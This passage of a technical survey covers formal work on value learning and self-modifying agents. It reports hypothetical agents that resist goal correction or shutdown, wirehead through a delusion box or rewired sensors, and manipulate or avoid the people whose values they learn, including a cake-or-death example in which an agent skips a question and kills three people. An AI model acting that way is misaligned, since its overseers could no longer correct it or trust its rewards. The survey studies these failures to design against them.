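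This might also remove the inconsistency. In an email to the researcher Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) explained that the function the agent learns can include every part of its definition, even changes to its utility function. An agent that expects these changes and has learned to account for them when calculating value should have no reason to prevent them.

But the agent still needs to know which values to use for each past step. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hibbard finds a problem with both obvious choices. Judging each action by people's values just before it teaches the agent to follow their changing values, but also gives it an incentive to change people so that they are easier to please. Judging all actions by people's values at one common date removes that incentive, but the designers have to keep moving the date forward, and the inconsistency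 returns.

Hibbard chooses the values just before each action and adds a filter. For an action at step i, let δ(n) be the score that people at a later time n give to everything that followed the action, minus the score that people just before the action give to the same events. A positive δ(n) means that people have become easier to please. The agent gives the action a value of 0 if it fails whichever of three conditions the designers have chosen:

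- δ(n) is never positive.
- The sum of all the δ(n) is not positive.
- The sum is not positive when later differences count for more, with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If δ is −0.1 at the first step and 0.08 at the second, the action fails the first condition because of the 0.08. It passes the second condition, since the sum is −0.02, but fails the third, since −0.1 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.06.

The filter counts any change that follows an action, whether or not the action caused it. If people became more content for some unrelated reason, a harmless action would lose its value. The filter could also reject education that taught people to appreciate what they already had, even though Hibbard wants the agent to follow human values as they develop.

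It also applies only to actions that the agent has already taken. To avoid a new form of manipulation, the agent would have to recognize that the manipulation resembles earlier actions that scored 0. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would always do this, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

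## Inferring values from the behaviour of others: Potapov and Rodionov, and Sezener

Hibbard's agent learns human values by querying a model of each person. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, instead treat the AI as an infant that picks up its values from more mature agents, whether people or other machines.

Potapov and Rodionov reject Hibbard's division of the agent's life into a learning stage and an acting stage. People with unknown values will be born later, so the agent can never finish its model. They also think a separate, perfectly safe learning stage is unnecessary, because an infant AI can't form a dangerous plan until its model of the world is rich enough to express one. This argument works only if the agent's values mature as fast as its abilities, and nothing in the proposal guarantees that.

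### Rewards that only start the learning

A reinforcement learner values a state of the world because it expects reward there. Potapov and Rodionov propose that people supply rewards only at first. The agent works out which states earned them, and from then on it values those states for their own sake.

AIXI can't do this because it has nothing to attach such values to. Each of its hypotheses is a single program that generates the whole history, and no part of the program has to represent a lamp or a person. The modified agent splits the program into a representation S, which contains general regularities, and short descriptions q₁, q₂, …, which each supply the details of one stretch of the history. Suppose 100 camera images of a room take 1,000 bits each. If S is a 900-bit program for drawing the room, and 20 bits are enough to specify where the furniture is in each image, the total falls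 from 100,000 bits to 2,900. The agent looks for the S that minimizes this total, and the descriptions then serve as states.

The decision rule is AIXI's, with these descriptions in place of whole programs:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \max_{p} \sum_{\{q_i\}:\,U(S\{q_i\}a_{<k}) = x_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(\{q_i\})}\, V_{km}^{p\{q_i\}}$$

Here x_{<k} is the past observations and rewards, p is a policy that fits the agent's past actions, and V is the total reward from cycle k to cycle m if the agent follows p and the descriptions are right. If the agent keeps only the terms in which the latest description is s and the next action is a, the sum gives Q(s, a), the value of taking that action in that state. The agent stores these values and later acts on them, either alone or added to new rewards.

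If the agent replaced S, its stored values would refer to states that no longer existed in its model, which is de Blanc's ontological crisis. Potapov and Rodionov therefore keep S and build new levels on top of it, each describing patterns in the level below. Teachers can then guide the agent by bringing about states that it already likes or dislikes, much as parents do with children. Potapov and Rodionov do not prove that this is safe.

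The agent may also learn to value the wrong thing. The lowest level describes short stretches of observations, so at that level a tidy room may look the same as a picture of a tidy room from a delusion box. An agent that seized the reward channel while it was being taught would learn that controlling the channel is valuable.

### An experiment with a dangerous state

Potapov and Rodionov tested a much simpler agent in a network with one starting state followed by ten levels of five states each. Every action leads to the next level, and the last level leads back to the start, so a round takes 11 actions. Each step gives a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, comparable to bodily pleasure. In one of the five final states, the only available action also brings a "social" reward of −100. All other social rewards are 0.

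During the first stage the agent receives both kinds of reward. It learns with SARSA, a standard algorithm that adjusts Q(s, a) after each step towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next step. The experimenters then store the learned values as Q′, switch off the social rewards and draw new somatic rewards at random. From then on the agent adjusts Q(s, a) towards a target that also includes the stored value:

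$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s_{\text{next}}, a_{\text{next}}) + \gamma_m (1-\gamma)\, Q'(s,a)$$

Here r is the somatic reward just received, γ discounts later rewards and γ_m controls how much the stored values count.

Two other agents served for comparison, one that continued to receive social rewards and one that had neither social rewards nor stored values. The table shows the reported percentage of bad states and, in brackets, the average reward per action. This average includes social rewards that the agent no longer received.

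| Network | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop | Stored values replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results | 2.1% (0.48) | 30.2% (0.0) | 2.1% (0.43) |
| Actions have random results | 9.2% (0.073) | 78.4% (−1.14) | 8.9% (0.076) |
| Random results, regular layout | 3.1% (0.16) | 60.0% (−0.85) | 2.1% (0.17) |

It is unclear what the percentages count. There are five final states, so an agent indifferent to the dangerous one should end only about one round in five there, yet the paper gives figures as high as 78.4%. The comparison between agents is still informative, and by that measure the stored values worked about as well as a permanent teacher.

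Potapov and Rodionov say this result was to be expected. The network has the same states in both stages and the agent sees them directly, so what it learned earlier still applies. The experiment shows that an agent can keep its values after the rewards stop, but it doesn't test whether the agent would wirehead, because the agent has no way to fake a state or seize a reward.

### Adopting another agent's values

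Permanent teaching could be difficult, so Potapov and Rodionov would prefer the agent to discover other agents' values for itself. Their agent describes the world as an environment program plus N programs for other agents, each with a guessed history of actions and observations. With N = 0 this is ordinary AIXI. If other agents exist, a model that includes them gives a shorter description of the history, and Potapov and Rodionov call the resulting preference for such models an "ethical bias".

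They checked this in a small world with two agents. The two-agent model started out longer than the model without the second agent, because it had to include that agent's rewards and the effects of every pair of actions. After enough cycles it became shorter, because the other model had to treat the second agent's choices as chance. But they did not make the first agent search for the two-agent model, or compare that model with others that had the second agent's values wrong.

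In another test, the first agent tried to learn what the second agent wanted without observing its actions. The first agent repeated the same action in a given state for some time and counted how often that state came up. If the second agent liked the result, it would tend to bring that state about again, so the first agent used the state's frequency to estimate the second agent's values. The second agent then received almost as much reward as it did when the first agent received the second agent's rewards directly.

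This method assumes that an agent likes what it visits often, which is reasonable only if the agent is good at getting what it wants. For example, a driver who sits in the same traffic jam every morning doesn't necessarily enjoy it. In their theoretical analysis, Potapov and Rodionov make the stronger assumption that the other agents plan as AIXI does.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner is given rewards and has to find good behaviour. Most methods also need information about the environment, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out, because an action reveals little about a person's goal unless the learner knows what the action does.

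Learning a reward function has advantages over copying the behaviour. The function is usually a shorter description of the task, it can carry over to new surroundings, and a machine can use it to do better than the person it learned from.

The learner also needs an assumption about how people choose. Early methods assumed that people choose the best action. Later methods often assume noisy rationality, under which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone picks coffee over tea 88% of the time, the learner infers that coffee is worth about 2 units more, since e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

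Some ambiguity always remains. For instance, doubling every reward does not change the best behaviour, but this is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments.

### Sezener's universal version

*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015), a short paper at AGI-15, applies inverse reinforcement learning in Hutter's setting. Sezener objects to Hibbard's interviews because what modelled people say they value may differ from what they do value. But the usual inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people act optimally or nearly so, which ignores the research on cognitive biases and rules out a machine that acts better than people do.

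Sezener describes a person with two programs. The reward program p_R reads the person's observations and produces rewards, much as areas of the brain such as the striatum do. The agent program p_A reads the observations and rewards and produces actions. Given a record of a person's actions a and observations o, the weight of a reward program is

$$m(p_R \,\|\, a, o) = \sum_{p_A:\; p_A(p_R(o),\,o)\,=\,a} 2^{-(\ell(p_R)+\ell(p_A))}$$

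The sum covers every agent program that would have produced exactly the recorded actions when given those rewards. Dividing by the total weight of all reward programs turns the weights into probabilities. No computer can calculate the sum, but Sezener suggests approximating it.

The formula makes no assumption about rationality, because p_A can be any program. It also does not assume that the person's policy or rewards stay the same over time. It does assume that both programs are deterministic and that the record is complete, but Sezener expects that a probabilistic version could relax both conditions.

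In Sezener's proposal, the designers would infer the values of several "good" members of society and give an AGI a mixture of these values as its reward mechanism. They would first have to adapt the values, so that a robot would want to provide people with food but not to eat it, and Sezener leaves this step open. The inferred program scores observations, so a machine that maximized the program's output could still wirehead by using a delusion box to show itself whatever the program scores highly.

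### Separating preferences from irrationality

The formula's lack of any assumption about rationality is also its main weakness. Suppose that a person always takes coffee instead of tea. One explanation combines a 10-bit program that rewards coffee with a 20-bit agent program that picks the drink with the higher reward, so its weight is 2⁻³⁰. Another, about as short, is that the person hates coffee and always picks the drink with the lower reward. A third combines a 2-bit reward program that always gives 0 with a 15-bit agent program that always takes coffee. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁷, about 8,000 times that of the first, so the formula gives more weight to the conclusion that the person wants nothing.

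Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the policy p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows this policy perfectly, so further observation can't help.

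Every reward function is then possible, because for each one some planner would produce the observed policy. Whatever the machine does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

A preference for simple explanations normally rescues learning from results of this kind, but here it doesn't. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour also determine the policy. With a few extra instructions, a program can convert them into one of these alternatives:

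- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs the policy.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of the three explanations can be much more complex than the true one, because each needs only the policy and a few instructions. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards also adds little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite. These results require a programming language in which the conversions are short, since a contrived language could give the true explanation an extremely short code.

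The same conversions work in Sezener's formula. Moving the reward program inside the agent program adds a few bits and produces an agent that needs no outside reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the true explanation is much more complex than these alternatives. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to state how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't separate the bias from the preferences. Even if this part of the argument were wrong, the true explanation would be at best about as simple as the false ones.

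### Replies

This result is a bigger problem for value learning than for science. Scientists also face rival theories that make the same predictions, but they can get by with a preference for simplicity because their predictions don't depend on which of these theories they choose. The forum post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that the aim here is to find preferences in order to satisfy them, not to predict people better. A machine that maximizes R will do the opposite of one that maximizes −R, although both predicted the person equally well.

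A more practical reply is to allow only certain kinds of planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's preferences together with false beliefs and biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Suppose a smoker pays a friend to hide the cigarettes tonight but buys a new pack tomorrow. Someone with steady preferences and perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for fewer options, so the behaviour is evidence of a bias and of a wish to smoke less. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would treat each purchase as evidence that the person wants to smoke. In an experiment, people given the same observations as the model also explained choices by systematic errors.

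This inference succeeds because the designers have already decided which patterns count as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions and argue that behaviour alone can't supply them. They are fairly optimistic about finding suitable ones, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which requires shared assumptions. A small set of these might be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. But people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so the choice of assumptions would affect whose idea of a mistake the machine uses.

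Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. To take it at face value, the machine must assume that the person is honest and knows what they want. The same applies when the person deliberately teaches the machine, as in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

More recent work suggests putting more psychology into the model. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single utility function discards the hierarchy among human values, and that inverse reinforcement learning confuses the total value of an outcome with the rewards that originally led a person to value it. A model that included this hierarchy and distinction could rule out the hypothesis that a person wants nothing. That structure would have to come from psychology or from the designers, so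 this approach answers Armstrong and Mindermann by supplying the kind of assumption they ask for.

A machine could also do without preferences. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes a universal agent based on inference instead of reward maximization. If such an agent only has to imitate people, it needs to predict their policy, which simplicity does help with. It doesn't have to separate the planner from the rewards. But it would then have no basis for telling people's mistakes from their aims, so if it imitated the smoker faithfully, it would buy the cigarettes.

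## Whether an agent would rewrite its own utility function

An agent that never fools its sensors could still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Omohundro argued that a rational agent wouldn't do this, because it would judge the change by its current goals. Between 2011 and 2016, several papers examined this argument formally and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

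### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let an AIXI-type agent rewrite its whole program. The environment can read the program but not change it.

Even an environment that can only read the agent's code can give the agent a reason to modify itself, because rewards can depend on which program the agent runs. The paper's test case is the Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent a very high reward for turning itself into a simpleton that can only ever take one default action.

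Suppose an agent normally receives a reward of 0.5 per step, the environment offers it 1 per step if it becomes a simpleton, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Accepting is worth 10, compared with 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 for refusing, so the agent is right to accept by its own utility function. But LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry points out that an agent that is wrong about the offer would do very badly, since it could no longer act. If a false offer leads to no reward, this agent should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine.

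The environment can adapt the offer to what each agent values, for instance by showing a goal-seeker the observations that satisfy its goal. Orseau and Ring conclude that the reinforcement learner, the goal-seeker and the knowledge-seeker would all accept it, but they are unsure about the predictor. A survival agent, which values only keeping its code unchanged, would refuse.

Mortality enters the theory because an agent that can rewrite its program can leave itself unable to pursue its utility function. Here only the agent can rewrite the program, whereas in Ring and Orseau's delusion box paper the environment can too. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment also runs the agent's computation. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it might alter its computer or memory.

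An agent that accepts the gambit gives up its abilities in order to serve its original goal. Whether an agent would give up the goal itself is a separate question.

### Hibbard's proof

In his paper on model-based utility functions, Hibbard addresses whether an agent would rewrite its own utility function. An agent with a model-based function has no reason to use the delusion box, but it could lose this protection by switching to a function that depends only on its observations.

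In Hibbard's model, a policy π looks at the history h and chooses both an action a′ and the policy π′ that will act next. A new utility function affects what happens only by changing the agent's behaviour, so this covers changes of goal as well. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

where γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example above. The present utility function u scores every later step, even if a different policy is acting by then. The ideal agent, π\*, always chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. If keeping π\* is among the best choices, it keeps π\*, because Hibbard sees no reason for an agent to go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, likewise rewrites itself only if it can prove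 that the new version is strictly better.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π\* never changes its policy. Suppose after some history, switching to another policy π′ were strictly better than keeping π\*. The value of each option is an average over the next observation, so π′ would have to do strictly better than π\* after at least one observation. But at that point π\* can choose any action and any next policy, including the ones π′ would choose, so π′ can't do better.

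The proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. If the environment could read the program, it could offer the Simpleton Gambit, and the agent might gain from a change to its program even if its behaviour stayed the same. If the environment could write the program, it could change the agent's goal without the agent choosing to change it. Hibbard accepts that a physical agent might make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

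Hibbard argues that Proposition 4 doesn't prevent the agent from improving its predictions. The agent can evaluate a new utility function in advance by predicting what it would do with it, but it can't use its present model to calculate how much better another model would predict. It improves its model by looking back at its history, a kind of learning the framework already includes.

### Three ways to value the future

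In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) investigate what happens when designers overlook self-modification. In their model, each action has an ordinary part, such as a chess move, and a part that sets the agent's next policy or utility function, so the agent can make any change at any step. This overstates what real agents could do, but if an agent with this much freedom makes no harmful changes, a more limited one won't either. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy can respond differently as the history grows.

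The main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility function returns the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent send a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends the command depends on how its designers programmed it to value the future.

Let u_k be the utility function in force at step k, and h_k the history up to and including that step. At step t, the agent might calculate any of these values:

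$$\begin{aligned} \text{Hedonistic:} &\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \\ \text{Ignorant:} &\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big] \\ \text{Realistic:} &\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big] \end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time, while the other two agents use their present one. "Same" means the agent expects its present policy to choose all later actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. "Real" means it expects each later action to come from the policy it has at that time.

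Suppose the chess agent earns an average of 0.5 per step if it plays well and 0.1 if it plays at random, and γ is 0.9. If it sends the command along with one last good move, its later self will be satisfied with any move and will play at random.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

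Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is optimal, because it gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour, since the new function gives 1 to any behaviour. In the worst case, the changed agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility and may be hard to shut down. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

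The ignorant agent assigns the same value to every modification of itself as to staying unchanged. It has no reason to change itself or to avoid harmful changes, so it might damage its own circuits by accident. Agents whose designers treat them as separate from their environment, as in Hutter's model, are typically ignorant.

The realistic agent is safe. If its first policy π₁ is optimal, then at every later step the policy π_t then in force satisfies

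$$Q_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

where Q₁ is the realistic value of an action under the original utility function. In other words, the action that the agent takes is always as good, by its original goal, as the one that its original policy would have taken. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent considers a next policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so choosing this policy would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The next policy must therefore act optimally too, and the same argument applies to the one after it.

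To be safe, an agent must foresee how a new goal would change its behaviour and judge the result by its present goal, as the realistic agent does. The ignorant agent judges by its present goal but doesn't foresee the change. A hedonistic agent might foresee the change, but it would judge the result by its new goal.

### From some optimal policies to all of them

Hibbard's value formula is already realistic in this sense, but Proposition 4 depends on the rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so it shows only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and let the agent break ties in any way. They prove that all optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, meaning that any changes they make leave their actions as good as before by the original utility function.

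Hibbard's conclusion also holds for agents that can't foresee the effects of modifying themselves. Such an agent rates every modification as equal to no change, so it would never modify itself if it required a strict gain. Without that requirement, it might make any change. Proposition 4 therefore doesn't show whether an agent avoids harmful changes because it foresees the harm or only because of how it breaks ties.

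The stronger result also means that designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. A penalty might prevent useful changes, such as a rewrite that lets the agent make the same decisions faster, and exempting only those changes could be hard.

The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach, so a later policy might still act badly in situations that its own choices rule out. It also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications, which excludes the Simpleton Gambit, just as Hibbard's assumption does.

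A stable goal also doesn't prevent wireheading. A realistic chess agent won't change its utility function to always return 1, because its later self would then win fewer games and receive less reward. But it may alter the chess program to give it full reward without winning. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover this possibility. A reinforcement learner with a stable goal could therefore still use a delusion box.

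### Agents that make small mistakes

The proofs assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose chosen action is worth at most ε less than the best one. One might expect such an agent to lose only about ε by modifying itself, but they prove that its expected loss, measured from step t onwards, can be as large as

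$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This happens because the agent discounts the future. At the start, it values a loss of δ from step t onwards at only γ^(t−1)δ, so it can accept a very large loss if the loss comes late enough.

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, and the whole 10 after 66. For example, the agent might modify itself to follow a policy that acts perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing from then on. Measured from the start, the loss is just under 0.01, so the agent may accept that policy. An ε-optimizer that couldn't modify itself would choose again at step 67 and could again lose at most 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss becomes total after about 900 steps.

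The formula averages over possible observations, so the agent can also do very badly much sooner if something unlikely happens. For example, it might choose a policy that earns nothing from the second step onwards after an observation with probability 0.001. The loss after that observation would be 9, but the expected loss is only 0.009.

If ε is 0, the formula gives a loss of 0, which is the result Everitt and colleagues proved. Their theorem therefore doesn't extend to agents that are only nearly optimal.

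Tětek and colleagues also study agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 for every history and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2. If the predicted probability of any set of observations is off by at most 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65. Neither limit grows over time, because the agent never makes a change that looks harmful given its nearly correct knowledge. The first limit applies only to utility functions that are nearly right for every history, which excludes one that gives full utility to a photograph of a bridge, because it is off by 1 for that history.

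These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that people can't correct it. Someone whose own preferences discounted the future at the rate γ wouldn't mind the late losses. But designers may use a discount only to make planning easier, and still care how the agent behaves years later.

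Real agents also need a practical way to evaluate their successors. The ideal agents calculate a successor's value exactly, while the Gödel machine has to find a proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain why this is difficult in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. If the agent's methods of reasoning about itself are too powerful, they become inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

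### Stable goals that are wrong

Goal stability is desirable only if the goal is right. Suppose designers build a cleaning robot that values the amount of dust it collects, then want it to value a clean floor instead. The correction is a loss under the robot's current utility function, because the robot would stop tipping dust out and collecting it again.

Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist attempts by others to change their goals. They infer this from their theorem, which doesn't cover the case because its model includes no one else who can change the agent. Tětek and colleagues see their results as a further argument for research on corrigible agents, which let people correct them. An imperfect agent might gradually get worse and need correction, but the usual reason for protecting its goal would also lead it to resist.

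A realistic agent might also remove parts of itself that its designers consider useful. For example, designers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it doesn't settle on a wrong model of the world. These actions usually lower its expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop taking them.

Value learning can fail if an agent learns by replacing its utility function, as in Hibbard's plan for periodic updates, because the agent then has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem because its utility function over histories never changes.

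## Value learners that can influence what they learn, and a remedy

Dewey's value learner has no reason to rewrite its goal, but what it ends up pursuing depends on evidence, and an agent can often influence the evidence it receives. Dewey claimed that the agent cannot purposefully shift the probability of a utility function. Whether this is true depends on how the designers choose P₁, which predicts histories, and P₂, which assigns a probability to each utility function given a history.

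### When Dewey's claim holds

The claim holds if P₁ and P₂ come from one joint distribution in which the right utility function, U, is already settled before the agent acts. Let P(U) be the prior probability of U, and let a be the agent's plan of action, which affects what the agent sees but not U. By Bayes' rule, the probability of U after a history H is then

$$P_2(U \mid H) = \frac{P(U)\,P(H \mid U, a)}{P_1(H \mid a)}$$

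Averaging this over all the histories that might follow the plan gives

$$\sum_H P_1(H \mid a)\,P_2(U \mid H) = \sum_H P(U)\,P(H \mid U,a) = P(U)$$

The average is the same for every plan, so no plan can be expected to favour one utility function over another.

Dewey's rule doesn't require a joint distribution. Designers specify P₁ and P₂ separately, so the two may be inconsistent. In the earlier example, a robot considers a guest equally likely to want tea or coffee. This time asking is free, and the right drink is worth 1 if it is tea and 0.6 if it is coffee. The wrong drink is still worth 0. If the guest answers truthfully, asking is worth (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 on average.

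Suppose that P₂ treats the word "tea", when picked up by the microphone, as proof that the guest wants tea, whoever says it. P₁ correctly predicts that the microphone will pick up the robot's own voice. The robot can then say "tea", serve tea and expect a utility of 1, although half of all guests want coffee. With a joint distribution, the probability that the guest wants tea would stay at 1/2, because the robot's voice sounds the same whichever drink the guest wants, and the plan's expected utility would be only 0.5.

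### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this kind of manipulation "motivated value selection". An agent that can predict answers to factual questions can also predict answers to moral ones. It can therefore choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or phrase the question to get the answer it prefers. In extreme cases it might threaten people, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

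Armstrong's main example is an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. One utility function gives 1 for each cake, the other gives 1 for each death, and the agent considers them equally likely to be right. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. If it acts without asking, it will cause three deaths, for an expected utility of ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks its programmer and has no idea what the answer will be, its expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it asks.

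But suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values remain evenly split until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, it would have given up some utility to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

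$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is right})$$

The left side is the agent's average belief in u after the action, and the right side is its belief now. The same rule holds for beliefs about facts, where someone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Under this condition, an agent that knows its programmer would say "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

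A reader of *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum version of the example, pointed out that the problem disappears if each possible world specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow. The programmer's answer is then a fact about the world even if the agent never asks for it, as in the joint distribution above.

Armstrong shows that the condition is too weak, using statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can produce either three of the easy option or one of the hard option, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easy. It will find out before it has to act and would then choose the easy one, so its expected utility is ½ × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard option is the moral one, it will produce one of that option and get a utility of 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet hearing it leaves cake and death equally likely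 to be right, so conservation of expected ethics still holds.

Armstrong's stronger condition requires the same equality given any fact h:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right} \mid h, a)\big] = P(u \text{ is right} \mid h)$$

The post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* gives more alarming examples of what the weaker condition permits. An AI that learns from people's answers could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes the average belief. The stronger condition excludes both robots if h can be the answer people would have given without interference. But Armstrong has no general method for designing an agent that satisfies the stronger condition for every fact, and suspects it may be too strong to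 be useful.

### Compensating an agent for a change of goal

Armstrong also offers a cruder method that lets designers replace one utility function with another. The agent maximizes u until it receives a signal to switch to v. Its utility then becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

The formula subtracts the utility the agent expects under the new goal and adds the utility it would have expected under the old one. Suppose a baking robot expects a utility of 5 if it goes on baking and 2 if it becomes a gardener. After the switch, its utility is v − 2 + 5, where v is its utility from gardening. It expects this total to be 5, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal to switch or by sending it itself. If it could influence which new goal it received, every choice would also be worth 5. To give "no switch" a definite meaning, the signal passes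 through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

Armstrong proves that this agent acts purely for u before the switch and purely for v afterwards, so it doesn't prepare for the change. The baker would ruin the garden for a slightly better cake, even if it knew it would be a gardener tomorrow. Armstrong accepts that this may be undesirable, but notes that indifference requires it. The agent also has no incentive to learn new values or to look after the mechanism that updates them. It might dismantle the mechanism for parts or build other agents without one.

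Small changes to the compensation can also defeat its purpose. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a study of whether machines would let people switch them off, describes a machine that is compensated on shutdown with the value it would have expected from then on. The machine might still avoid the off button if another route is worth more, and it might build other machines that can't be switched off.

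### Value reinforcement learning

At AGI-16, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which people can teach a value learner with rewards. The agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and a test based on conservation of expected ethics stops it from faking that evidence.

In their model, a principal, such as a chess judge, has the true utility function u\*. The principal observes the state of the world s and sends out an inner reward ř = u\*(s). The agent never sees this. It receives an observed reward

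$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where d_s is the delusion function, which describes what the sensors do to rewards in state s. If the sensors work properly, d_s leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has rewired them to report a win, d_s returns 1 whatever the judge decides. For simplicity, the agent takes one action and receives one reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B contains its predictions about states and rewards, where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C contains its beliefs about the utility function, starting with a prior C(u). This prior also implies a probability for each reward, C(r | s), which is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r. B takes tampering into account, whereas C(r | s) is the probability that an honest judge would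 send r in state s.

After observing r in state s, the agent eliminates every utility function for which u(s) is not r and rescales the rest. This gives it new beliefs, C(u | s, r), and it values an action by the beliefs it would then have:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

If the agent's actions are unrestricted, it is no better than an ordinary reward maximizer. Every utility function that still has nonzero probability after the update gives the state a value of exactly r, so the last sum always equals r. V(a) is therefore the expected observed reward, and the agent maximizes it by rewiring its sensors.

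### The test and the proof

Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take only consistency-preserving actions. An action passes the test if, for every state s that it might lead to and every possible reward r,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

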